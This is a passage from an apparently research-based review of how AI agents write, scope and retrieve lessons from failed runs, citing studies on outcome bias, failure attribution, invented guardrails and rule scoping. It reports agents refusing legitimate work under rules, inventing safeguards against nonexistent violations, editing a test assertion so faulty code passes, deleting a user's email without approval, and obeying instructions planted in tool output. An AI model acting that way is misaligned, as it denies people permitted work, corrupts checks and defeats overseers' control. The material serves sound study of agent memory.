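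Organizations can also learn from failure over much longer periods. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai used the history of orbital rocket launches to test whether an organization's past successes and failures predicted how well its later launches went. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge faded more slowly.

That study was observational, so it can't rule out every other reason why launches improved, and it doesn't show how the learning happened. A failed launch usually leads to an investigation and often to a redesign. A redesigned part protects the next rocket whether or not its engineers have read about the failure. Madsen and Desai's result is therefore good evidence that organizations can learn from failure, but it provides very little support for keeping a database.

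### Why debriefs can work while databases go unused

In a debrief, people discuss their own mistake while they still remember it, and they often do a similar task soon afterwards. Database entries are written for strangers, who may read them years later while doing quite different jobs. These readers have to find an entry and decide whether it applies, without being able to ask the author what happened.

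This is a plausible explanation, but much of it is inference. The meta-analyses mostly compared debriefs with no debrief, rather than with a written lesson from the same incident. GAO measured awareness and use of databases in some organizations, and otherwise relied on interviews and documents. Neither kind of research shows how much of the difference comes from timing, discussion, or keeping the same people. The Army survey comes closest, since the same commanders rated both the exercises and the written packages, but the exercises included far more than debriefs.

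Agents that use failure notes fall somewhere between a debriefed team and a database. Reflexion is quite like the team because it retries the task it has just failed, while a learned playbook is more like the database because it carries lessons to new tasks. The debrief results therefore give more reason to expect gains on retries than on unfamiliar work.

The comparison with people is also limited. After a debrief, a soldier remembers the exercise and the argument about what went wrong, and can use both to judge when the lesson applies. An agent starting a new session has only the note, unless its software also supplies the record of the original failure.

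## How a wrong lesson gets written from a real failure

An agent that has only the note must rely on the writer's diagnosis. The board that investigated the loss of Mars Observer listed several possible causes because it could not settle on one. A failure note usually names a single cause in a sentence or two. Often a model writes the note right after the run, with a record of what the agent did and that the task failed, but no record of why.

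### Finding the decision that caused the failure

Suppose one agent misreads a figure, another uses it in a calculation, and the final answer is wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why the outcome of a run rarely reveals the decision behind it. A lesson about checking calculations would not address the mistake, because the calculation was done correctly.

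In failure attribution, researchers look for the step responsible for a failed run, usually the earliest error that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed. A transcript doesn't show what would have happened after a correction, so choosing the step is a judgement. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels of the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous.

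Recent models often misidentify the step that caused a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave transcripts of failed runs to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models named the exact step in 43–52% of the short transcripts, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25–39% of the long ones, which averaged 29.

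Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, maps how each step in a run used the results of earlier ones. At best, it found the exact step where the error occurred in 52.7% of 184 failed runs, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. It came within three steps in 72% of the runs, which may be close enough for a useful note. It reached 80.3% on a benchmark of errors that researchers had planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

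Better diagnosis seems to produce better notes. Deng and colleagues used DeFA in place of the usual failure analysis in Trace2Skill, a system that turns trajectories into written skills. The system wrote its skills from 100 spreadsheet tasks and was then tested on 100 others. Accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original analysis. This is good evidence, although it comes only from spreadsheet tasks.

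A writer with too little information may invent the diagnosis. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied logs of Reflexion agents doing simulated household tasks, where the only feedback on an attempt was whether it had succeeded. They picked out 16 tasks on which the agents' reflections had become repetitive, and found that none of the 121 reflections mentioned the object the task was about. One agent, which had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave.

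Dixit and colleagues then used a program to find the actions that had achieved nothing and add them to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that mentioned the right object rose to 86%, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, so most of them were probably too hard for it. The original logs came from GPT-3.5, a very old model. GPT-4o mini, which is newer but no longer recent, named the right object every time without the program's help. Mistakes as crude as the one about the tomato are therefore probably rare now, but a bare pass or fail still doesn't identify the cause of a failure, so a newer model has to guess it.

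### When no decision was bad

Sometimes an agent fails after making the right decision. For example, an agent might need to export a report with one of two tools that cost the same to use. Tool A works 90% of the time and tool B works 60% of the time. The agent picks A, and A times out. Whoever writes a note from this run could easily conclude that A is unreliable and that the agent should use B. An agent that follows the note will fail in about 40 of every 100 runs instead of 10.

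This mistake is an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this bias in people in 1988.

Writing a note after every failure makes the mistake hard to avoid. A tool that works 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and an 88% chance in twenty, so the agent will eventually write a note about a failure of its best tool.

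The failure is still some evidence against A, because A might have broken. Let *p* be the chance, before the run, that A had stopped working altogether. A broken tool always fails and a working one fails 10% of the time, so after one failure:

chance that A is broken = *p* ÷ (*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*))

If *p* was 1%, the chance that A is broken is now about 9%, and A still has about an 82% chance of working next time. Switching to B makes sense only if *p* was above roughly 5%. To write a good note, the writer needs to know how often such tools break, which can't be learned from a single trajectory.

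### A test with eleven models

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake. The study used 256 synthetic "worlds", each a routine job, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, with two interchangeable tools and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%, a gap so wide that one more success or failure could not change which tool was better.

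In a scripted run, an agent read the log, chose the better tool because it was more reliable, and hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using a slightly modified version of the instruction ReasoningBank gives its lesson writer after a failure. In a fresh session, the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, then named the tool it would call first on the next run. The memory item was the lesson from the failure, a lesson from an otherwise identical run that had succeeded, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool.

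Nakayashiki registered the protocol, fixing and publishing the methods and analysis code before the main run. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse one in 11.6% of next runs when given the lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4% with the irrelevant fact and also 0.4% with the lesson from a success.

The main estimate allows for any effect of hearing about the failure without the lesson. After a success, models chose the worse tool 0.1% of the time, both with the lesson written from that success and with the irrelevant fact. So the estimate is:

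(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The lesson added no evidence about the tools beyond what the model already had in the log and the previous result. However, the prompt identified the memory items only as coming from earlier runs, so a model could have treated the lesson as based on wider experience.

The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half where it did not. The two halves used different worlds, so this comparison is only descriptive. Without the statement, a model that switches tools may suspect a fault that is still present, as in the calculation above, so not every switch is a clear error. The 4.2-point effect is harder to excuse because the statement ruled out a persistent fault.

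Good luck did much less damage. When the scripted agent chose the worse tool and succeeded by luck, models repeated that choice 0.4% of the time with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain part of the difference. After a failure, the writer is supposed to work out why the run failed and to prefer "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which assumes that something needs to change. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation directly.

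Some of the lessons look reasonable. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. In the next session it cited that advice and started with the worse tool, although nothing had failed yet in the new run. The problem may lie as much in how the model applied the lesson as in how it wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool.

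Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name would not have identified the harmful ones. Two-thirds of Claude Opus 5.5's lessons named the tool, but that model never chose it, whereas Grok 4.7 chose it 10.5% of the time even though none of its lessons named it. Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 almost entirely ignored the bare order to use the worse tool, yet both followed lessons that led them to it. A developer who tests an agent's memory only with planted orders could therefore miss harmful lessons.

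### Changing the instruction to the writer

Nakayashiki also tried two other ways of asking for the lesson. The first added three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions that told the writer to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. It cut the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. It cut the rate to 3.1%.

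The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

| Model | Lesson, ReasoningBank instruction | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
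| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The study classed the six models from Qwen 3.8 Max to Grok 4.7 as letting luck in one outcome affect their next decision. For the other five, it ruled out an effect of 10 points or more but not a smaller one, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna probably have a small effect. Neither rewrite helped Mistral Large 4 much.

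The neutral instruction is easy to add and looks worth trying, but it might stop a model from learning from failures that matter. Every failure in the study was temporary, so Nakayashiki could not check whether a writer allowed to make no changes would still warn about a permanently broken tool. The neutral version also changed two things at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

The study has other limits. Each model read one lesson, once, and picked one of two tools without running it. Real agents have many notes and possible actions, and we don't know how often they face a choice like this. They may also lack a reliable log, which could make a bad lesson more persuasive. The same model wrote and read each lesson, so the results don't show whether Qwen, for example, writes worse lessons or trusts them more. Nobody has replicated the study yet. Nakayashiki used Claude Opus 5.5, one of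 the unaffected models, for most of the design and analysis, but the scoring leaves little room for favouritism because it only checks which tool a model named.

### Guardrails against failures that never happened

A writer who expects a failure may find one in a record that contains none. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a model reads records of an agent's past runs and then revises the software around the agent, including its prompts and guardrails. They built a simple board game and showed models records of games in which every move was labeled "legal". The models could add any of four guards or none. One guard blocked violations of a "special rule" that did not exist.

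When the records showed nothing unusual, the models never added that guard in 60 attempts. In other records, the player sometimes moved to the same square twice, which the game allowed. With these records, the models added the guard in 15 of 60 attempts and justified it with violations that had not happened. One wrote that repeating a square "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice." When the records did contain an illegal move for the guard to block, the models added it in all 60 attempts, so the mistaken additions were not simply due to being bad at the task.

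Wang and colleagues found that the invention needed three conditions, and removing any one of them brought it down to zero:

- **A pattern that resembles a familiar rule.** Many board games restrict repeated moves or occupied squares. Patterns with no such association, such as moves that kept to one column, produced no invented failures in 180 attempts.
- **A rule list that might be incomplete.** The inventions stopped when a short note told the models that the labels covered every rule.
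- **An instruction that assumes failure.** The original prompt spoke of "failing games" and asked for guards to remove the failures. The inventions also stopped when the prompt spoke of "logged games" and asked for whatever guards the records warranted.

The last condition is quite close to ReasoningBank's request to explain why a run failed. Both experiments suggest that people who build such systems should avoid telling the writer that something must be fixed.

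A neutral prompt did not keep the useless guard out once the models worked in rounds. Wang and colleagues ran a loop that kept every guard unless it lowered the score, and never removed one. By the fourth round, 11 of 60 runs had added the useless guard, although the prompt showed a perfect score throughout. A stricter loop accepted only changes that raised the score. On games that included some real violations, it still accepted the useless guard twice, bundled with useful fixes. When a model had to cite a game containing the failure, and a program checked the citation, the runs added all the real fixes and never the useless guard. Few deployed agents have a program that can confirm a failure so exactly, but it is easy to ask a writer to cite the incident.

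The effect is narrower than 15 in 60 suggests, because GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 cases and two of the five models produced none. The invented guard did no damage in this game because it had nothing to block. Wang and colleagues first thought they had found a much larger effect in a security setting, where 59 of 60 attempts seemed to include unnecessary defences. That effect disappeared once they corrected flaws in the test, some of which had made the defences reasonable.

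### Letting the agent reopen the record

A wrong lesson does less harm if the agent can check it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) introduce WikiTrace, a memory system that links each lesson to a summary and the full trajectory of the run behind it. The agent sees all the lessons at the start of a task. It is told to open the source run whenever an action fails, or if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

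Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases, across several memory systems, in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the runs and judged the cause of each failure. It linked 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. The most common fault was that the item was wrong, which happened in 70 cases. In the other linked cases, the agent applied a sound item outside its scope, misused it or overlooked a better one. The model found no link to memory in the rest of the failures, many of which may have been due to chance.

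One wrong rule concerned a household task in which the agent has to examine an object under a lamp. Under the rule, the task was complete once the lamp was on, whether the agent held the object or left it beside the lamp. But in one of the runs the rule was drawn from, the lamp was on and a pencil lay next to it, and the task did not end until the agent picked the pencil up. A later agent applied the rule to a vase, declared the task finished and failed. The rule was drawn from successful runs, so successes can also produce bad lessons.

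To measure what the links add, Lee and colleagues gave another agent the same lessons without the source runs. They counted how often each agent failed a task that it usually solved without memory. This regression rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. Rerunning the agent with no memory gave 9.7%, so much of what looks like harm from memory is ordinary variation between runs. WikiTrace averaged 90.2 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for the lessons alone and 79.5 with no memory.

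Lessons from failed runs were more useful than lessons from successful ones, but also riskier. On PlanCraft, a crafting game, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, agents scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and highest with both. But when the agent could not see the runs behind its lessons, its regression rate was highest with lessons from failures alone, at 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. With access to those runs, the rate fell to 7.1% on PlanCraft but only slightly, to 8.9%, on ScienceWorld.

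In one PlanCraft case, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a crafting procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with WikiTrace opened the record of the successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task. The agent that had only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed.

In the three simulated text worlds, agents opened the records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Agents that opened a record after a problem or a doubt about a lesson scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when they opened one although nothing had gone wrong. The agents chose when to look, so these differences may not be entirely due to the records.

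Reading the records can't explain the whole advantage, because WikiTrace agents also did better in runs where they opened none. They reported using fewer lessons in those runs. The instruction to check lessons may have made them more selective, and a developer could add that instruction without building any links.

A link doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. WikiTrace's summaries of failed runs are also guesses a model makes from a pass-or-fail result. Only the trajectory shows what happened. The system never edits a stored lesson, so even after one agent discovers that a lesson is wrong, the next agent receives it and has to discover the error again.

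## When a rule works beyond the case that produced it

A writer can diagnose a failure correctly and still write a harmful note, because the note will affect tasks the writer never saw. Lawmakers face the same problem. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalization that applies to a class of events. The rule serves a purpose, but the class of events it covers rarely matches that purpose exactly.

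### Rules that cover too much and too little

Schauer's example is a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed." Greenawalt (1997), in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, supposes that the rule is there to prevent disturbances. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes a guide dog that would disturb nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it doesn't mention other animals that would cause a disturbance, such as the bears and pigs Schauer suggests.

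The mismatch arises because a rule depends on one property, whatever else is true of the case. *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) explains that the restaurant's rule applies to a dog whatever its other traits, although being a dog only makes a disturbance more likely. Careful drafting helps, but even a rule that seems to fit perfectly can go wrong in a situation nobody imagined. Schauer adds that large categories are more likely to misfit than small ones.

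Failure notes are especially prone to this because many of them come from a single incident. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer argues that judges may make worse law when they write a rule while deciding a case that is unlike most of the cases the rule will cover. *The Trouble with Cases* extends the argument to regulators who write rules after a notorious event and wrongly assume it was typical. Both arguments are about people, but a model that writes a lesson right after a failed run is in much the same position.

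When a rule doesn't fit a case, the harm it does depends on how the reader treats it. A waiter who treats "No dogs allowed" as a rule of thumb will think about its purpose and let a guide dog in, but one who treats it as binding will turn the dog away. The stricter approach has some merit, because waiters may misjudge dogs, and Greenawalt notes that a firm rule saves them from assessing each animal's temperament.

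An agent can treat a note as a rule of thumb only if it knows the note's purpose, which is a good reason to write the purpose down. But an agent that is allowed to ignore a safety note whenever it sees no danger will also ignore it when it has missed the danger. Binding notes therefore make most sense for severe harms, and rules of thumb for ordinary mistakes.

### A pagination rule that many runs supported

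The IBM system's pagination rule, "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned," was a misfit of this kind. It failed in the run that Jayaram and colleagues describe because the agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page.

Suppose the list has 12 items. The table shows what the agent does after each request.

| Request | Items returned | Original rule, agent assumes 20 | Original rule, agent knows the limit is 5 | Repaired rule, limit set to 5 |
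|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| 2 | 5 | – | Continues | Continues |
| 3 | 2 | – | Stops | Continues |
| 4 | 0 | – | – | Stops |
| **Items collected** | | **5** | **12** | **12** |

The original rule fails only when the agent's guess at the page size is too high. Even a full page then looks short, so the agent always stops after the first one and gets a partial list that looks complete, with no error message. If the guess is too low, the agent still gets the whole list and makes at most one unnecessary request.

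The repaired rule is to "pass an explicit page limit and loop until a page comes back empty." The IBM team could instead have narrowed the original rule by adding "if you know the page limit," but that would probably have worked less well, because this agent acted as if it did know. Under the repaired rule, the agent no longer has to guess, though it usually has to make one extra request. The rule is still a generalization, and if a service repeated its last page instead of returning an empty one, the agent would keep looping.

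After the repair, the agent again passed the task that the old rule had broken, and its score on the hardest group of tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. That rise is about four tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five as noise, so the recovered task is better evidence that the repair worked than the higher score is.

The faulty rule had looked trustworthy because many episodes had produced it. IBM's system gives each guideline a "support" count, the number of separate lessons merged into it. Jayaram and colleagues had expected a lesson with high support to be safe. But the count goes up whenever another run yields the same lesson, including runs in which the agent happened to have the right limit. No number of such runs can show what happens when the guess is too high.

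The count can even make a bad rule more influential. When the system selects guidelines for a task, it always includes those with a support of three or more, even if they are wrong. Jayaram and colleagues concluded that support measures how often a guideline recurs, not whether it is correct. They said they would not let such a memory run unattended without some signal of whether its guidelines are correct or current.

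### Testing a lesson on similar cases

A more direct way to find an over-broad lesson is to try it on tasks where it might do harm. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, did this in a diagnostic study. After each task, an agent wrote a lesson in its own words. The researchers then compared the agent's performance with and without that lesson on four groups of tasks:

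- **Source replay:** the original task and slight variations with the same solution.
- **Near transfer:** tasks that follow the same pattern but differ in wording, names or context.
- **Boundary contrast:** tasks that look similar but to which the lesson should not apply.
- **Archived success:** tasks that the agent had already solved.

An automatic checker scored each attempt from 0 to 1. For each group, Tang and colleagues calculated:

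score change = average of (score with the lesson − score without it)

A positive change on near-transfer tasks means the lesson is useful beyond the case that produced it. "Boundary harm" is the size of any drop in the average on boundary tasks, and "archive harm" is the same measure for tasks the agent had already solved.

These measures are averages, so fixed tasks can cancel out broken ones. A lesson that broke three boundary tasks and fixed three would show no boundary harm.

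Tang and colleagues found that many lessons helped on near-transfer tasks but did harm on boundary tasks. They also rated how specific each lesson was, giving higher ratings to lessons that stated conditions, triggers or exceptions. Broad lessons did substantially more harm than specific ones on boundary tasks and on tasks the agent had already solved.

Errors also built up as the agent added more lessons, even when it kept only those that improved its score on the original task. Rerunning the failed task, the obvious check on a new note, can't show that the note is too broad.

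The link between breadth and harm does not prove that breadth caused the harm, because a writer who has misunderstood a failure may also write a vague lesson about it. In a second, more direct test, Tang and colleagues took lessons that were both useful and harmful and added a condition to each, based on the boundary tasks it had broken. Many of the narrower versions kept much of their benefit and did less harm. However, the researchers tested them on the same tasks they had used to write the conditions, which probably made the repairs look better than they were.

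The team's full method made a similar repair to a calendar rule, and the paper's appendix gives figures for it. The original rule applied to any request that mentioned "reschedule" and told the agent to edit the existing event rather than create a new one. The rule failed when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or only a changed reminder. The narrower rule applies only if exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time.

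| | Original rule | Narrowed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain on tasks where the rule should help | 10.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Failures on tasks chosen to expose misuse | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Average loss on tasks already solved | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |

The full method is designed to build new test tasks after it narrows a rule, which makes its test fairer than the diagnostic study's. Narrowing removed about a quarter of the benefit, which seems worthwhile here. But with only sixteen tests, a rule that fails on 10% of such tasks would still pass them all about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

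Some rules cannot be repaired this way. One candidate rule was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several tasks but failed on 5 of the 16 chosen to expose misuse. Those 16 included attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions. Tang and colleagues could not find a condition that separated the good cases from the bad ones, and their method rejected the rule. The action itself was unsafe, so limiting when the agent took it would not have been enough.

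### Writing the scope into the rule

If vague scope causes harm, requiring every note to state its scope should help. Tang and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their full system stores each lesson with a precondition, an action, an expected effect and a way to check it, and tests the lesson before keeping it. When they let the system store free-form text instead, the share of accepted lessons that damaged performance on other tasks rose from 3.6% to 11.3%, and the average gain from a lesson fell from 12.9 to 9.2 points. The free-form version dropped all four fields at once, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the precondition.

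*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses a five-field format. Its example comes from an agent that had to fix a bug without changing the tests. When a test failed, the agent changed the test's assertion, the line that states the correct result, so that the faulty code would pass.

| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When | The situation in which the rule applies | The task requires a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug |
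| DoNot | The action to avoid | Change the assertion to get around the failure |
| Unless | When that action is allowed | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Instead | A safe way to continue | Fix the code and rerun the test |
| ApplyAt | The stage of work at which to check the rule | Changing the project and validating the result |

A vague version of this rule might be "never modify tests." That would stop the agent from correcting a faulty test, which the Unless field allows. The Instead field gives the agent an alternative, because an agent that knows only what to avoid may give up on the task.

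Dai and Wang reduced 461 records of coding-agent failures to 15 rules. They merged two rules only if both restricted the same decision under equivalent conditions and gave the same safe response. A general rule could replace a specific one only if it kept the specific rule's exceptions and did not forbid any additional legitimate work. These safeguards are sensible because merging similar notes can easily lose their conditions.

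Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks they had not used when writing them. Each task combined legitimate work with one trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them, for 600 runs in total.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
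| Took at least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or skipped legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

An action counted as abnormal if it went beyond the task, damaged the project or its environment, handled a failure unsafely, or reported something the evidence did not support. These actions fell sharply with the rules, which rarely introduced new problems. Forty-one tasks had abnormal runs only when the rules were absent, while three had them only when the rules were present.

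In 58 of the 300 runs with rules, the agent also refused or abandoned work it could have done safely, although the rules stated exceptions and alternatives. Stating a rule's scope clearly therefore does not ensure that the agent will apply it only within that scope. The rise in unnecessary refusals was too large to be due to chance, though the drop in completed legitimate work, from 49% to 42%, could be.

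One reason may be that exceptions require judgement. *Playing by the Rules* describes a trade-off in which a rule that leaves more to the reader's discretion fits more cases but gives the reader more chances to make a mistake. "Never modify tests" is easy to follow but sometimes wrong. The five-field version is right more often, provided the agent can tell whether the user has asked for a change to the test.

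The experiment does not show how much the format contributed, because Dai and Wang did not compare their rules with vaguer ones based on the same failures. Every task contained a trap, so the results don't show how often the rules would interfere with ordinary work. All the runs used one software project, and the people who judged them could see which agent had the rules. The reduction in abnormal actions is probably real, but its size may differ in other projects or with newer models.

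### Rewriting the inbox rule

The rule that OpenClaw reportedly saved after deleting Summer Yue's email was to show the plan, get explicit approval and then execute. It doesn't say which actions need approval. Read literally, it would make the agent ask before opening a message, and it would hold up the overnight cleanup job that a user had approved in advance. In AgentGuard's format, the rule might read:

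- **When:** the next action would delete, archive or move email.
- **DoNot:** take that action without the user's approval.
- **Unless:** the user has already approved a job that clearly covers these messages, and has not withdrawn that approval.
- **Instead:** list the messages and the proposed action for each, then wait for a reply.
- **ApplyAt:** before each batch of changes to the mailbox.

This version lets the agent read mail freely and run the scheduled job. The end of the Unless field also covers "stop" messages like Yue's. Checking before each batch gives the agent a chance to notice such a message, but only if the software delivers it while the job is running.

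The new rule is longer but still does not cover sending email, cancelling meetings or deleting files, any of which could do as much damage. Changing the When field to "any action on the user's data that is hard to undo" would cover those cases. But the agent would then have to judge what is hard to undo, and it might ask for approval too often.

### When a rule is too narrow

Each detail of the original incident that a rule requires makes over-inclusion less likely, but also makes the rule less likely to apply again. A rule limited to Yue's inbox on the day she connected it would never block legitimate work, but it wouldn't prevent another deletion either.

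Jayaram and colleagues describe a lesson general enough to be useful. An assistant on IBM's watsonx Orchestrate platform tried to submit an expense claim with a receipt in HEIC, an image format the claims tool did not accept. It had to convert the file and submit the claim again. The system drew the lesson that the assistant should convert unsupported receipts before submitting them. Later, another employee had a receipt in a different format, TIFF. The assistant retrieved the lesson, converted the file to PDF and had to submit the claim only once.

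A note to convert HEIC receipts would not have covered the second claim. A note to convert every receipt would have covered it, but also caused unnecessary work on receipts that were already acceptable. The useful note named the cause of the failure, an unsupported format, and left out incidental details such as the employee and the file type. This is only one example, which the team chose to illustrate success, but it suggests a good way to set a note's scope. This approach depends on a correct diagnosis, because a writer who doesn't know why a failure happened can't tell which details are incidental.

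Dai and Wang follow a similar principle. They replace project names, file paths and error messages with general descriptions, but only if this does not change when the rule applies. This caution is reasonable because a detail that looks incidental may be the condition that makes the rule correct, as the page limit was in IBM's pagination rule.

A rule can be harmless and still not worth keeping. Among the 380 candidate lessons that Tang and colleagues examined in one run, some were safe but gave little benefit outside the case that produced them. An over-broad rule leaves evidence when the agent refuses a request or fails at a task it used to complete. When a rule is too narrow, the agent fails just as it would have without the rule, so a developer who looks only for damage caused by notes will not find it.

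## How many notes to show an agent, and when

An agent has to decide whether each note applies to what it is doing, even when the note's scope is carefully stated. With 200 notes in its context, it has to make 200 such decisions at every step. The software around the model can take over some of these decisions by choosing which notes the model sees and when.

| Delivery | What the agent sees | What can go wrong | Examples |
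|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Every note, from the first step to the last | The agent follows notes that don't apply or overlooks ones that do | CLAUDE.md, ExpeL's list of lessons |
| At the start of a task | Notes that seem relevant to the task | The software has to choose before anything has gone wrong | ReasoningBank, one mode of IBM's system |
| After a failure | A few notes that match a problem the software has just detected | The software misses the problem, or the damage is already done | Sentry |

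### How Sentry delivers a lesson

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, argue that a lesson about a failure helps only while that failure is happening. One of their examples is to broaden a search query after repeated searches return nothing relevant. This is good advice for an agent that is stuck, but a distraction for one that has already found what it needs. Their system, Sentry, runs alongside the agent and keeps its lessons out of the agent's context until something goes wrong:

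1. Sentry checks whether the environment can execute the agent's next action. If it can't, perhaps because a tool call lacks an argument, Sentry asks the agent for a corrected action. This step uses no lessons.
2. If the action is valid, a model reads it along with the agent's last five rounds of reasoning, action and observation. The model looks for a lack of progress, such as looping or failing to stop, and for poor reasoning, such as relying on facts the agent has not observed. If it finds neither, the agent carries on and sees no lessons.
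3. If the model finds a failure, it labels it, for example as "repetition or looping." Sentry then retrieves at most five lessons about the same type of failure, preferring those that share the most labels.
4. The agent receives the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the lessons, and chooses its next step.
5. Ten rounds later, a model judges whether the agent has stopped the failing behaviour and gone back to making progress. This model does not see the task's score.
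6. Only if the agent recovered does Sentry store a new lesson, which describes the pattern that should trigger it and the repair that worked.

A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, ran the agent and all of Sentry's checks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Sentry raised the agent's average reward from 0.170 to 0.468. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, it raised the share of bugs fixed from 20% to 30%. Sentry used 54% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than the agent alone.

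The best evidence that Sentry's guidance itself helps comes from a test by Ji and colleagues. They took 200 points at which Sentry was about to give guidance and continued the run from each point twice, once with the guidance and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with guidance and 33.5% of the runs without it. The run with guidance scored higher in 74 pairs, but it scored lower in 25 and tied in the rest, so even a few lessons matched to a diagnosed failure can make things worse.

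Guidance did more harm when the agent didn't need it. In a version that gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not anything was wrong, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the score of the agent working alone.

Checking for recovery before storing a lesson also mattered. When the researchers removed this check, the reward fell from 0.468 to 0.343. The check is a sensible guard against wrong diagnoses because it is meant to keep out repairs that didn't work, but it isn't perfect. Members of the research team reviewed 99 of the recovery judgements and agreed with about 82% of them.

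### What lessons cost when they are always visible

To measure this harm, Ji and colleagues first tested ACE, the system that keeps a learned playbook as separate bullet points. They let ACE build a playbook on 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others. Removing the lessons about failures from the playbook raised the agent's reward on WebShop from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, which recreates recorded tasks from real websites, the same change raised the average share of steps completed from 0.562 to 0.643.

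In one WebShop run, an agent with ACE's recovery rules found a matching product and only had to click "Buy," but it kept comparing alternatives and never bought the product. Rules like these may still have been useful to an agent that was stuck.

The removed lessons might have been bad ones, so this test can't show that the timing was at fault. A second experiment deals with this problem by using the same lessons for both versions of the agent. Both could receive lessons from a fixed playbook after a failure, but one also had the whole playbook in its context throughout.

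| | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay, steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Sentry without lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Sentry, lessons after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| Sentry, lessons after a failure and whole playbook always visible | 0.296 | 0.599 |

Making the playbook always visible removed about 60% of the lessons' benefit on WebShop and 44% on Mind2Web Replay, though the agent still did better than it had without any lessons. Ji and colleagues did not test an agent that had the playbook in its context but received no lessons after failures, so the result shows that adding a permanent copy of the playbook makes Sentry worse, but not how well the playbook would work alone. Scores varied by only about 0.02 between runs, but every run used the same 50 tasks, so the size of the effect could differ on other tasks.

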